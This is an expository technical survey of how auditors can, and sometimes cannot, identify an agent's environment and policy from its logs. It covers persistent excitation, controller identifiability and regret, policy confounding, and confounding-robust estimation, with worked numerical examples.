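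The amount of probing needed depends heavily on the policy's complexity. Suppose an agent has two actions that both respond to the present state, with no memory or delay. If the auditor probes only the first action, the second remains an exact combination of the state variables, so its effect cannot be identified. The auditor has to vary the second action too, or find a log in which the policy for it changed.

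### What remains identifiable when excitation is incomplete

Sometimes the actions cannot excite the whole system. Consider a house with two rooms and a heater that affects only the first. Let x₁ and x₂ be the rooms' deviations from their usual temperatures, with

x₁(t+1) = a x₁(t) + c x₂(t) + b u(t)

x₂(t+1) = h x₂(t).

If the second room starts at its usual temperature and nothing disturbs it, x₂ is always zero. A well-probed log can then be used to estimate a and b, but it contains no information about c or h. The fitted model will be reliable until something changes the second room's temperature, such as an open window.

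Ulusarslan and colleagues prove a general version of this. They define the visible subspace as the smallest subspace that contains the starting state and every direction in which actions can push the state, and that the dynamics never carry the state out of. If the states and actions within it vary enough, every system that fits the log has the same dynamics there and the same response to actions. Outside it, the dynamics can be anything. With n state variables and v visible dimensions, the log leaves n(n − v) numbers undetermined, which in the two-room house are c and h. Actions that are persistently exciting of order v + 1 provide enough variation, even if the system is not controllable.

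They tested this on 270 simulated systems with ten state variables and between five and ten visible dimensions. Without noise, three of four standard fitting methods recovered the visible part almost exactly, although large errors remained in the full model when part of the system was hidden. The fourth, which trains a model by gradient descent, did not fully recover even the visible part. The researchers measured these errors using the true visible subspace, which an auditor would not know, but estimating the subspace from the data gave similar results when the noise was low.

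The starting state also made a large difference. All of the simulated cases were fully identifiable when every entry of the starting state was nonzero, but only 27% were when each entry had a 25% chance of being nonzero. An auditor who cannot act on some part of a system may therefore be able to learn about that part by starting the system in a different state. Combining several such experiments narrows the set of possible systems further.

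The theorem does not guarantee that the log with u = −0.7x identifies the environment. The actions in that log affect the system's only state variable, but they do not vary independently of it.

### Discovering equations from narrow trajectories

In the examples so far, the auditor knows the form of the equations and estimates the numbers in them. Equation-discovery programs search for the form as well. *The Dynamics of Discoverability* (Gallo, Anselmi and Lazzari, 2026) studies how the success of these programs depends on the states in the data. Earlier studies had compared different systems, so a failure could have come from either the data or a harder equation. Gallo and colleagues instead changed a single number in one system, a three-equation model of the atmosphere called Lorenz-84. Depending on that number, the system settles at a fixed point, repeats a cycle or behaves chaotically.

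Two very different programs were applied to data from one fixed point, one small cycle, one large cycle and five chaotic settings. SINDy chooses terms from a fixed list, and PySR evolves formulas by trial and error. Scores ran from 0 to 1, with higher scores for correct terms with accurate coefficients. With noise-free data from the fixed point, neither program scored above 0.25, whether it had 20 observations or 10,000. On the small cycle, SINDy levelled off at about 0.64 and PySR at about 0.89. On the large cycle and the chaotic data, both scored at least 0.99 with about 2,100 observations.

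The matrix M, with the candidate terms as its predictors, explains most of this pattern. Its smallest eigenvalue was zero at the fixed point, about 0.00006 on the small cycle, and between 0.0016 and 0.005 on the large cycle and in the chaotic settings. Gallo and colleagues show that the number of observations needed to separate two equations grows in proportion to the noise variance divided by the average squared difference between their predictions. The sample-size calculation for probing follows the same rule, because the predictions from two values of b differ only by the probing signal times the difference between the two values.

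Prior knowledge helped only when the data already contained some information. When the researchers restricted the programs to the terms in the true equations, both recovered the small cycle's equations perfectly, but at the fixed point SINDy still scored 0 and PySR 0.49. This is a problem for auditing good controllers, which are often meant to hold a system near a fixed point. The next section explains why well-trained policies tend to provide so little excitation.

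The researchers also removed every true term from the programs' options. No score then exceeded 0.16, yet on two of the five small-cycle trajectories SINDy's wrong equations predicted held-out data almost perfectly. Gallo and colleagues illustrate how this can happen with a circular orbit, where the distance from the centre never changes, so gravity and a linear spring can produce exactly the same motion.

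An auditor can calculate the smallest eigenvalue before fitting any model, so using it as a warning sign takes little work. But Gallo and colleagues have not tested how well it predicts success by itself, and their experiments used simulated systems in which every state variable was visible.

More varied data can help a great deal. *LLM-ACES* (Abhyankar, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed this on 122 simulated systems. A language model suggests which mathematical operations the equations may contain. The program fits several candidate equations, finds a starting state from which their predictions diverge, and runs the system from there. When two predicted trajectories differ, at least one must be wrong by at least half the distance between them. On the 63 systems in the ODEBench benchmark, this method recovered the correct form of 70.8% of the equations, while the best method that used only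 the original trajectory recovered 20.1%.

PySR provides a cleaner comparison because the researchers ran it with and without extra trajectories. It recovered 18.7% of the equations from the original trajectory and 62.3% when a search procedure chose additional starting states. When a different procedure chose them, it recovered only 22.6%, so some extra trajectories help more than others. On a subset of 30 systems, Abhyankar and colleagues also replaced their chosen starting states with random ones. The number of systems recovered fell only from 26 to 23, which suggests that random variation can provide much of the benefit.

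### When the policy and the environment both change

Excitation matters just as much when the auditor wants to learn the policy. *On the Identifiability of User Adaptation in Co-Adaptive Neural Interfaces* (Waggoner, 2026) examines an experiment by Madduri and colleagues in which people controlled a cursor with electrical signals from their muscles. A decoder program translated the signals into cursor movements and adapted to the user while the user adapted to it. For each short period, Madduri and colleagues fitted a linear rule relating the user's muscle signals to the positions of the cursor and target. They interpreted changes in this rule as evidence that the user was adapting.

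Waggoner argues that the data do not establish this. A new decoder changes how the cursor moves and therefore which situations the user faces, so the fitted rule can change even if the user's policy does not. Suppose a user responds to an error x with x − 0.1x³, so that the response levels off as errors grow. If the errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, the best-fitting straight line has a slope of 0.925. If a new decoder doubles the standard deviation to 1, the slope falls to 0.7. To an analyst, the user would seem to have become less responsive. Similarly, an auditor who compares an AI agent's behaviour before and after a tool update could mistake a change in its circumstances for a change in its policy.

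Waggoner also shows that the opposite mistake is possible, because a user who changes can produce the same fitted rule as one who does not. His construction depends on short periods of data or on states that do not vary in every direction. This theoretical argument does not show that either mistake occurred in the experiment. The regression recovers users' policy if they respond linearly, keep the same policy within each period and face sufficiently varied states.

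He suggests adding random changes to the decoder so that the states vary for reasons unrelated to the user. This would fix a lack of variation, but the slope in the example above would still depend on the size of the errors. The analyst would also need a model that allows a curved response.

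## Does a well-trained policy hide the facts that matter for reward?

While an agent is still learning, it tries different actions, and the results help correct its model of the environment. As its policy settles, it stops trying alternatives, and its log no longer has the variation needed to check that model. Trying alternatives reduces reward in the short term, but an agent that stops too early may keep a worse policy permanently. How much reward it loses depends on what it hasn't learned, because correcting some mistakes about the environment would not change the best policy.

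### Settling on a wrong model

Many learning agents use *certainty equivalence*, which means they estimate the environment from the log so far, act as if the estimate were correct, and update it as new data arrive. Borkar and Varaiya (1979), in *Adaptive control of Markov chains. I. Finite parameter set*, studied this method for Markov chains, which are systems that move randomly between states. In their setting, the probability of each move depends on the current state, the action, and one unknown parameter. The agent has a finite list of possible values for the parameter and a policy for each. At every step, it picks the value that makes the log most probable and follows the policy for that value.

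They proved that the estimate converges to a value that predicts the same transitions as the true value under the policy chosen for that estimate. New data therefore cannot show that the estimate is wrong, although the two values may predict different transitions under other policies. The proof assumes that the true value is on the list and that the chain can get from any state to any other. It also assumes that each transition is either impossible under every value and action or always has at least some minimum probability.

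Clifton (2013), in *Numerical Methods for Parameter Estimation in Stochastic Systems*, simulates a small example from Borkar and Varaiya's paper, a chain with two states. From state 1, the chain moves to state 2 with probability 0.5 + (2 − u)α, where u is the action, and otherwise it stays in state 1. From state 2, it always returns to state 1. The true α is 0.02, and the agent's list of possible values contains 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. The agent takes action 1 if its estimate is 0.02 and action 2 otherwise.

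The agent starts in state 1 with action 1. If the chain moves, the most likely value of α is 0.03, and if it stays, the most likely value is 0.01. Either way, the agent switches to action 2, which makes the probability of moving 0.5 whatever α is. It never gets any more information about α, so it keeps the wrong estimate it formed from a single observation.

Mandl showed in 1974 that the estimate converges to the truth if any two possible values of the estimated quantity predict different transitions whatever action the agent takes. Mete, Sheikh and colleagues call this condition highly restrictive in *Optimistic World Models* (2026). The condition fails even for a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, because playing one machine gives no information about the others.

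### Why only pessimistic mistakes last

In the main example, let the noise have variance 1 and let the agent pay a cost of 0.56x² + u² at each step, so that it has to weigh deviations against effort. The best policy has the form u = −kx. To find the gain k, solve

P = 0.56 + a²P / (1 + b²P)

for the positive number P, which is also the lowest possible average cost per step. The best gain is then

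k = abP / (1 + b²P).

With a = 1.2 and b = 1, P is 1.4 and the best gain is 0.7. With a = 0.85 and b = 0.5, P is about 1.25 and the best gain is about 0.40. So the two environments have different best policies, even though they produce identical logs under u = −0.7x.

An agent in the environment with a = 0.85 and b = 0.5 has a model with a = 1.2 and b = 1, and it uses a gain of 0.7. The model correctly predicts that half of each deviation will carry over to the next step and that the average cost will be 1.4. A gain of 0.40 would reduce the cost to 1.25, but the log contains no evidence of this.

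An agent that makes the opposite mistake corrects it from its own data. If the environment has a = 1.2 and b = 1 but the agent's model has a = 0.85 and b = 0.5, the agent uses a gain of 0.40. It expects about 65% of each deviation to carry over to the next step, but about 80% does, and a few hundred steps are enough to show the difference.

Mete, Singh and Kumar explain in *The RBMLE method for Reinforcement Learning* that this asymmetry is general. Once the estimate has settled, the agent earns exactly the average reward that its model predicts, which is the most any policy could earn if the model were true. The real environment allows at least as much, since the agent is already earning it. So if the estimate settles on a wrong model, that model can underestimate the best achievable reward but never overestimate it.

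Kumar and Becker used this fact in 1982 to design a remedy. Their method adds a bonus to each model's likelihood, and the bonus is larger for models with higher achievable reward. Its weight grows without limit, but more slowly than the log, so the bonus determines the choice between models that fit the data equally well, but the data eventually outweigh it when one model fits better. In the main example, the bonus favours the environment with the lower achievable cost. The agent then tries a gain of 0.40, and the new data show whether that model was right.

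Mete, Sheikh and colleagues argue that current deep-learning agents can get stuck in the same way. DreamerV3, for example, fits a world model to recorded experience and then trains its policy only on trajectories the model generates. The researchers added a term to the world model's training objective that pushes its predictions towards outcomes with higher reward. On Atari100K, a benchmark of video games, the average score rose from 97% to 153% on a scale where 100% is human performance. In Private Eye, where rewards are rare, the modified agent earned nearly twice as much as the original after 40 million samples, but in Montezuma's Revenge the two reached the same score.

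These gains fit the diagnosis, but they are indirect evidence for it. Optimism could also raise scores just by making the agent try more things, even if the original agent had not settled on a wrong model. Optimism also complicates an audit, because the agent's world model may predict better outcomes than the data support.

### Which hidden differences matter

*Controller Identifiability* (Liu, 2026) gives a test for whether the facts that an optimal policy hides would change that policy. The test applies to linear environments in which the agent observes the whole state and incurs a quadratic cost that penalises every action, as the cost above does. In the environment with a = 1.2 and b = 1, the test works as follows.

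If the best policy, u = −0.7x, stays fixed while a changes by p and b by q, the fraction of a deviation that carries over changes by p − 0.7q. The changes to a and b are therefore invisible when p = 0.7q.

Invisible changes are exactly those with zero *Fisher information*. Fisher information measures how strongly the probability of the data depends on a parameter, and its reciprocal is the smallest variance an unbiased estimate can have. Here the information per step is the average of (px + qu)², which must be positive for persistent excitation. Under u = −0.7x, it equals (p − 0.7q)² times the state's variance of 4/3, which is zero for every invisible change.

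Now calculate how the best gain responds to an invisible change. *Controller identifiability* holds if its rate of change is zero in every invisible direction. With one state variable and one action, Liu's formula says that a small invisible change in which b rises by q raises the best gain by

q P (a − bk) / (1 + b²P).

In the example this is about 0.29q. Raising b by 0.01 and a by 0.007 would leave the log unchanged but raise the best gain by about 0.003, so controller identifiability fails. Liu also proves that when the condition holds, all sufficiently close environments that look the same under the best policy have the same best policy.

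An agent that fails the test may not lose much. The agent that uses a gain of 0.7 where 0.40 would be best incurs a loss 12% above the minimum. An auditor may care far more about the same mistake, because it determines whether deviations grow or shrink when someone switches the agent off.

If a = 0, the agent doesn't need to know b. A deviation disappears by itself after one step, so acting can only lower the reward, and the best gain is 0 whatever b is. The agent never acts, and its log contains no information about b. Liu gives a larger example in which one part of the environment has memory and another has none. The agent has to learn about the part with memory, but it can leave the other part alone and never learn how its actions would affect it. Those effects would matter if a developer later gave the agent a new target that required acting on that part.

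Ignorance is also harmless in the case that Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee studied, where actions are not penalised and only the ratio a/b matters, because the invisible changes are exactly those that preserve this ratio. *Regret Lower Bounds for Learning Linear Quadratic Gaussian Systems* (Ziemann and Sandberg, 2022) reports that Gevers and Ljung found in 1986 that the best experiment for designing a controller of this kind is to run that controller. When actions are penalised, running the policy no longer reveals exactly the information needed to design it.

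### When no ignorance is harmless

The formula shows that, with one state variable and one action, the best policy makes a − bk zero only if a is zero. For any other a, every invisible change alters the best gain.

With several state variables, *a* becomes a matrix. It is *nonsingular* if no combination of the state variables vanishes in one step when the agent does nothing and there is no noise. Liu proves that when the matrix is nonsingular, controller identifiability holds only if the optimal policy's data identify the whole environment, apart from redundant parameters that don't affect the dynamics. So if the data leave anything else undetermined, that includes something that would change the best policy. This result covers many physical systems, because any linear system that evolves continuously has a nonsingular matrix when its state is recorded at regular intervals.

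When the matrix is singular, there can be harmless gaps. If it has n dimensions and rank r, and the agent has m actions, there are at most m(n − r) independent invisible changes under controller identifiability. *On Adaptive Linear-Quadratic Regulators* (2018) reports a related result for agents that learn as they act. Effective control of the environment guarantees that the agent's estimates converge to the truth only if the matrix has full rank.

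These results make good performance evidence of a correct model only when the agent performs nearly as well as one that knew the dynamics from the start. The stuck agent in the main example does not perform that well, but an auditor cannot tell this from the agent's own log.

### What the missing information costs

*Regret* is the total extra cost an agent incurs over T steps compared with an agent that knew the dynamics from the start. The main example shows how regret depends on what the best policy reveals.

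Suppose first that the agent knows b = 1 and has to learn only a. Every step of ordinary operation gives it information about a, so after t steps the squared error of its estimate is proportional to 1/t. This error makes the gain slightly wrong, which adds about 2.3/t to the regret at step t. Over T steps, the total regret is about 2.3 ln T.

If the agent knows neither a nor b, it has to probe. A probing signal of variance s² costs 2.4s² per step. Let E be the sum of these variances over all the probing steps. Probing then costs 2.4E in total and leaves a squared error of about 1/E in b. The resulting error in the gain costs about 0.27/E at each later step, so the regret is roughly

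2.4E + 0.27T/E.

More probing raises the first term and lowers the second. The best compromise gives a regret of about 1.6√T. These rough calculations assume small errors and a short probing phase, but the difference between them is large:

| Number of steps | Regret if b is known | Regret if neither is known |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 21 | about 160 |
| 1,000,000 | about 31 | about 1,600 |

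Liu proves that there are three possible rates:

- If no small change in the environment alters the best gain to first order, regret stays below a fixed bound.
- If some visible change alters it but no invisible change does, regret grows like log T.
- If an invisible change alters it, regret grows like √T.

The theorem assumes that the designer already has an approximate model and that the true environment lies within a distance of it proportional to T^(−1/4), where T is the planned number of steps. This distance shrinks as T grows. When T rises from 10,000 to a million, T^(−1/4) falls from 0.1 to about 0.03. The rates describe the smallest regret that any learning method can guarantee for every environment within this distance. The lower bounds also require a sufficiently smooth noise distribution.

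At this distance, an agent can do fairly well by ignoring its data and keeping the controller designed for the approximate model. Its gain is then wrong by at most an amount proportional to T^(−1/4). The extra cost per step is proportional to the square of that error, so the regret over T steps is at most a multiple of √T. So when controller identifiability fails, no learning method can make regret grow more slowly than it does for an agent that never learns, although learning may reduce the regret by a constant factor.

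The proof uses the fact that the agent can learn about invisible changes only by departing from the best policy. The information it collects is at most proportional to its regret plus √T. If the regret were much smaller than √T, the agent would have too little information to choose the gain accurately, and its errors would raise the regret back to √T.

If uncertainty does not shrink with T, controller identifiability does not always guarantee logarithmic regret. The regret bound includes an extra term proportional to Tr⁴, where r is the largest possible distance between the model and the truth. This term disappears if the state matrix is nonsingular.

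Liu also built a learning method that estimates only the visible part of the environment and leaves the rest at its initial value. In simulations of 16,384 steps, the error in the controller kept falling, while the error in the full model levelled off at about the size of the part the method never estimated.

### The question of uninformative policies

Liu's theorem answers a question that Ziemann and Sandberg raised in 2021. They studied environments where the agent knows a but not b, and called an optimal policy *uninformative* if its data carry no information about some change that would alter the best policy. They proved that regret must then grow at least like √T, and asked whether logarithmic regret is always possible otherwise.

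With one state variable and one action, if a is known, the optimal policy is informative about b whenever the agent acts at all. This doesn't always hold with two actions. Suppose a room has two equally strong heaters that cost the same to run, so the best policy always uses them equally. If one heater were slightly stronger and the other weaker by the same amount, the log would look the same, but the best policy would use the stronger heater more. The agent can learn about this difference only by running the heaters unequally, which is wasteful according to its present model.

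In their later paper, from 2022, Ziemann and Sandberg explain the obstacle with an approximate equation in which the Fisher information in any policy's data equals that in the optimal policy's data plus an amount of the order of the regret. A policy whose data are much more informative than the optimal policy's must therefore perform noticeably worse. They also extend the √T limit to some environments where the agent sees only noisy measurements of part of the state.

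Liu proves that the answer to their question is yes in the local setting. Liu also replaces their criterion with one that covers environments where both a and b are unknown. When a is known, an optimal policy is uninformative exactly when controller identifiability fails.

Less is known about nonlinear environments. In *Logarithmic Regret for Nonlinear Control*, Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) prove that regret can grow as slowly as a power of log T if the optimal policy's own data are persistently exciting. The agent needs an exploratory policy at first but can later learn from ordinary operation. This condition is stricter than Liu's because the data must identify every unknown parameter, including those that do not affect the optimal policy. Wang and colleagues note that linear environments with a quadratic cost generally fail the condition when both a and b are unknown.

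When an agent's sensors are limited, small gaps in its data can do more harm to its performance. Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers*, study agents that learn a controller from a fixed dataset and observe the state only through noisy measurements. They derive a minimum performance loss that no learning algorithm can avoid. This loss is larger when the best controller is more sensitive to a parameter and the data contain less Fisher information about it. In classic fragile control problems, even small modelling errors greatly reduce performance, so an agent needs a great deal of data. An auditor can use the same two quantities to decide what to probe, giving priority to parameters that strongly affect the controller but about which the data contain little information.

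### Using the policy as evidence

An auditor who knows the cost function may be able to recover the hidden facts without any probing, if the agent's policy is optimal. In the main example, a gain k is optimal only if

k = bP(a − bk),

where P is the average cost under that policy. The log supplies the other numbers: k is 0.7, a − bk is 0.5 and P is 1.4. The equation becomes 0.7 = 0.7b, so b = 1 and a = 1.2. Of all the environments that could have produced the log, this is the only one in which the policy is optimal.

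The calculation fails to recover the environment of the stuck agent, which operates where a = 0.85 and b = 0.5. Its policy and log are the same as before, so the calculation again returns a = 1.2 and b = 1, which are the values in the agent's model of the environment. To tell whether the calculation has recovered the environment or only the agent's model of it, the auditor needs evidence from outside the final log, such as a record of what the agent tried before its policy settled, or a short test with a different gain.

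## How does a fitted model mistake the policy for the environment?

The stuck agent's log fits two environments because its policy never varies. More generally, an auditor can mistake a product of the policy for a fact about the environment in three ways. The policy may never take some action, so the log contains no evidence of what that action does. The agent may react to something the auditor did not record, and the auditor then attributes its effects to the agent's action. Or the policy may create a correlation between two variables that disappears when the policy changes. The agent itself can also mistake this kind of correlation for a fact about the environment.

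### An action the agent never takes

*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (Yu, 2026) gives a very small example. An agent can take action 0 or action 1 but always takes action 0. In one environment, both actions lead to outcome 0. In the other, action 0 leads to outcome 0 and action 1 leads to outcome 1. The agent's logs from both environments contain only action 0 followed by outcome 0.

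In a variant of this example, action 0 gives a reward of 0.5 in both environments, while action 1 gives 1 in the first and 0 in the second. Someone who has only the log must choose action 1 with the same probability p in both. Their expected loss, compared with the best choice, is (1 − p)/2 in the first environment and p/2 in the second, so it is at least 0.25 in one of them. Copying the agent risks a loss of 0.5. A single trial of action 1 would identify the environment, because the outcomes in this example have no noise.

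The missing condition is *positivity*, which requires every action the auditor asks about to have some chance of occurring in every situation in question. The main example violates it too, but its environment is linear, so a small probing signal was enough. An auditor has no such shortcut for predicting what happens when a coding agent deletes a file it has always left alone. Auditors can check positivity by counting how often each action occurs in each kind of situation, although the counts become small when there are many kinds.

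A fitted model will still make predictions where it has no data. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) describes a world model fitted to data from a policy that almost never enters one region of the environment. Errors about that region barely affect the fit, so the model can assign a reward of 20 to a state whose true reward is negative, and an agent that plans with the model will go there. *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) reports a similar error in agents that learned passively from recorded data. In a simulated maze, one agent's world model produced an image with the ball near the goal when the ball was in a region new to the model.

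### Something the agent saw and the log omits

In Yu's other example, the agent sees a fair coin Z, which the log omits, and plays A = Z. Both actions occur half the time, so an auditor who counts actions will find nothing wrong. In one world the outcome is Y = A, and in the other it is Y = Z. In both worlds, half the log entries have A = 0 and Y = 0, and half have A = 1 and Y = 1. But if someone forces A = 1, Y is 1 with probability 1 in the first world and one half in the second, because forcing the action doesn't affect the coin.

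Suppose a maintenance agent restarts a website whenever the hosting company announces the end of an outage, and the website then works again. An auditor who doesn't see the announcements cannot tell whether the restart repaired the website or the website would have recovered anyway. The regression bias in the settled example has the same source, because the disturbance v affected both the action and the outcome.

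The condition that matters here is *exchangeability*, which means that among situations that look the same in the log, the agent's choice is unrelated to what each action would lead to. This holds in the world where Y = A but not in the world where Y = Z. Since the two worlds produce identical logs, no calculation on the log can test it.

*Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows the effect on a learning agent in the video game Pong. A strong player could see its opponent when choosing shots, but the recording of its play hid the opponent's position. This made shots to the centre look more effective than they were. The researchers trained several versions of DQN, a method that estimates the long-run reward of each action with a neural network, and none of them learned to play effectively from the recording.

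### Regularities that the policy creates

A log can mislead even when it contains every relevant variable. Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek (2023) show this in *Bad Habits* with a maze that has a green goal and a purple goal. The agent must finish at the goal that matches the colour of a signal, which it sees only at the start but can remember. The reward is +1 for the correct goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for every step.

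If the agent moves at random, predicting the reward at a goal requires both the location and the signal. Under the optimal policy, the agent immediately goes up after green and down after purple, and the two paths do not overlap, so an agent on the upper path must have seen green. From the second step onwards, location alone is enough to predict every reward and to choose the agent's moves.

Suau and colleagues call this *policy confounding*. A summary of the state, such as the agent's location, is confounded if its predictions are right when the policy brings the agent there but can be wrong when someone places the agent there. An agent following the optimal policy always earns 1 on reaching the green goal, but an agent placed there could earn 1 or −1, depending on the signal.

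To test whether agents learn the shortcut, the researchers trained them with PPO, a common reinforcement-learning method that updates a policy using only that policy's recent experience. They then tested the agents in the "Frozen T-Maze", where ice in the middle of the maze made them slip between the upper and lower paths. The routes this produced were also possible in the original maze, but the trained agents could no longer choose the correct goal. Their scores on the icy maze rose early in training, then fell once they committed to their preferred paths.

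The researchers also changed only the signal in the agent's stored observations and measured how much the action probabilities changed. After 10,000 training steps, the signal strongly influenced the agent's actions at the top right of the maze, near the goal. After 100,000 steps, that influence had disappeared, and the signal mattered only at the start. So the agent itself had stopped using the signal near the goal. A fitted model that ignores the signal there would describe the agent's policy correctly but would be wrong about the maze.

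Agents trained with DQN, which also learns from older experience, did well in both mazes when they stored the last 100,000 steps. When they stored only the last 10,000, their scores on the ice fell too, because nearly all of that experience came from similar policies.

Later work looks for the cause in the training method. *Breaking Habits* (Suau, 2025) studies a corridor called Key2Door, where the agent must fetch a key from one end and open a door at the other. Near the door the agent almost always has the key, so it can learn to go for the door without checking. Moving towards the door from the last position scores 1 with the key and 0 without it. If the training update uses these raw scores, the rare case without the key contributes nothing. The update can instead use the *advantage*, which is the score minus the average for all situations the agent treats as the same. For an agent that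 moves at random, the advantage is about 0.31 with the key and −0.70 without it, so the rare case has the larger effect.

Agents trained on advantages did well in the altered versions of all three test mazes, and agents trained on raw scores did poorly. PPO normally uses advantages, but most implementations rescale them in each batch, which removes this effect. Suau suggests that the rescaling explains the failures in 2023, and PPO failed again in Key2Door with rescaling switched on. He draws no conclusions about more complex environments and says advantages do not guarantee that an agent learns the true causes.

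Delgrange and colleagues show how the same kind of shortcut can spoil later attempts to improve the policy. Suppose an agent treats two states as one because its usual action works equally well in both. A different action earns 2 in the first state, which occurs 90% of the time, and loses 20 in the second. An agent that rarely experiments will probably see the gain before the loss. If it then switches to the new action in both states, its average reward is 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 20 = −0.2. To address this, Delgrange and colleagues limit how far each update can move the policy, so the agent's data stay relevant to its new policy.

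It is unclear how common policy confounding is outside toy mazes. Suau and colleagues point to earlier reports of game-playing agents that relied on a timer or background clouds, which happened to track their progress. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a related failure in language-model agents, but they planted the false pattern themselves. They trained an agent on mathematics problems and factual questions. The factual questions usually required a web search, and each carried a meaningless tag. When they later put the tag on school mathematics problems, the agent searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without it, so a test that scored only the answers would have barely shown the change.

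### Recording inputs and randomising actions

Recording everything the agent receives, including the omitted cause Z, does not by itself separate the two worlds. Yu notes that adding Z to the log restores the information the agent used. But in both worlds, every entry in the fuller log has Z = A = Y. The auditor now knows about the coin but has a positivity problem, because the log never contains action 1 with Z = 0.

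Recording the agent's inputs works if its actions also vary when those inputs do not. Suppose the agent follows the coin only 90% of the time. In the coin world, Y = Z as before. In the action world, Y is 1 with probability 0.9 after action 1 and 0.1 after action 0, whatever the coin shows. Without Z, the logs from the two worlds still have the same statistics. With Z, the auditor can look at the 5% of entries that have A = 1 and Z = 0. In those entries, Y is always 0 in the coin world but is 1 with probability 0.9 in the action world.

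This remedy assumes that the record of inputs is complete. An auditor who can run the policy can test this by feeding it the recorded inputs and comparing its action probabilities with the actions it took. An auditor who has only the log cannot run this test. *Transportable Offline Reinforcement Learning in Presence of Unmeasured Confounding* (2026) warns that recording every relevant factor can be expensive or impossible. Recording them should be easier for a software agent, whose inputs are already data, than for a doctor with years of clinical experience. More recording would not help in the T-Maze, since the log already contains the signal.

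Randomising the actions solves the original coin problem even if nobody records Z. If the auditor forces action 1 ten times and Y is 1 every time, the probability of that result in the world where Y = Z is 1 in 1,024. The random choices must be unrelated to every hidden cause, which the auditor can ensure by making them.

To prevent policy confounding, randomisation must also produce the situations that the policy normally avoids. In the T-Maze, replacing 20% of PPO's actions with random ones during training kept its scores on the ice from falling, but the same change was not enough in Key2Door. Suau's calculations help explain why. Even an agent that moves at random has the key 83% of the time when it is next to the door, and an agent that takes the best action 90% of the time has it 99.9% of the time. An auditor can count how often the log shows the agent next to the door without the key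 and, if there are too few cases, start the agent in that situation.

### Proxies for a hidden cause

If the auditor can neither record the hidden cause nor randomise, imperfect measurements of that cause, called proxies, may help. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes methods that use two proxies, one connected with the action and one with the outcome. The proxies must be independent of each other once the hidden cause is fixed.

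In the example where the agent follows the coin 90% of the time, suppose the log contains two unreliable readings of the coin, V and W. Each is correct 80% of the time, and their errors are independent. The auditor takes the entries with action 1 and splits them by V:

| Entries with action 1 | W reads 1 | Y = 1 in the coin world | Y = 1 in the action world |
|---|---|---|---|
| V reads 1 | 78.4% | 97.3% | 90% |
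| V reads 0 | 61.5% | 69.2% | 90% |

In the coin world, the success rate rises as W reads 1 more often. A straight line through the two points gives the success rate for any frequency of W reading 1. Over the whole log, W reads 1 half the time, where the line gives 50%, which is what forcing action 1 would produce. In the action world, the line is flat and gives 90%. The auditor does not need to know how accurate the readings are for this calculation.

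The auditor can check that W's frequency differs between the two groups. If the agent followed the coin exactly, the frequency would be the same in both, and there would be no line to draw. The method also depends on V having no connection with the outcome except through the coin and the action, which the auditor cannot confirm from the log.

Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2025), in *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Under Confounding*, use an agent's past and present observations as the proxies. This requires a hidden cause that persists, such as a patient's frailty. They point out that the method fails if the cause is redrawn independently at every step, because earlier observations then contain no information about it.

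A test of the method used simulated intensive-care patients. Each had one of four recorded health states and an unrecorded risk level, high or low, that influenced the doctor's treatment. A model fitted in the ordinary way predicted one step well, but its errors grew quickly over longer forecasts. The corrected model had smaller errors from the second step onwards, although the policy learned with it earned only about 1.4% more reward. The theory does not cover this simulation. It requires an invertible matrix linking the observations to the full states, but there are four possible observations and eight combinations of health and risk, so the matrix is not square and cannot be inverted.

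### Bounding the strength of confounding

Without usable proxies, an auditor can still ask how wrong the fitted effect could be if the hidden cause had only a limited influence on the agent. *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) develops this approach for agents that make a series of decisions. It assumes that, in any recorded state, knowing the hidden cause would raise or lower the odds of an action by at most a factor of Γ.

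When the agent follows the coin 90% of the time, the overall odds of action 1 are 1 to 1, and the odds when Z = 1 are 9 to 1, so the true Γ is 9. The agent takes action 1 too rarely when Z = 0, with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5, so each of those entries should count five times. Each entry with Z = 1 should count 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56 times. The auditor doesn't know which entries are which. The calculation therefore tries every set of weights that Γ allows and that averages 1, and reports the lowest and highest results:

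| Assumed Γ | Probability that forcing action 1 gives Y = 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.85 to 0.93 |
| 3 | 0.80 to 0.93 |
| 9 | 0.50 to 0.94 |

The true probability in the coin world is 0.5, so an auditor who assumes that Γ is at most 3 will report a range that excludes it. The auditor cannot detect this error from the log, because the action world fits the same log with no confounding. The problem is worse in the original coin example, where the agent copies the coin exactly, so no finite Γ is large enough. For any finite Γ, the calculation returns exactly 1 with no range around it, so the auditor sees no sign of uncertainty even though the answer is wrong in the world where Y = Z.

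In four small simulated tasks, Bruns-Smith tested how much confounding these bounds could tolerate while still guaranteeing that a new policy was better than the logged one. With a limit on Γ alone, the guarantee failed before Γ reached 3 in three tasks and at about 6 in the fourth. Adding a limit on how strongly the hidden cause affects the next state can tighten the bounds, if someone understands the environment well enough to set that limit. *Robust Counterfactual Policy Optimisation via Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2026) uses a limit of this second kind, and as it is relaxed, the paper's possible transition probabilities approach the full range from 0 to 1.

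The bounds assume that the hidden cause is redrawn at every step, whereas the proxy method of Venkatesh and Malikopoulos requires it to persist. In one grid-based task, the estimated value of the new policy was −0.36 assuming no confounding, and Bruns-Smith's lower bound was −0.41. An earlier method by Namkoong and colleagues, which allows persistent causes, gave −2.39, even though only the first step was confounded. An auditor can partly check which case applies. If adding earlier history to the present state and action improves predictions of the next state, either the hidden cause persists or the recorded state is incomplete in some other way.

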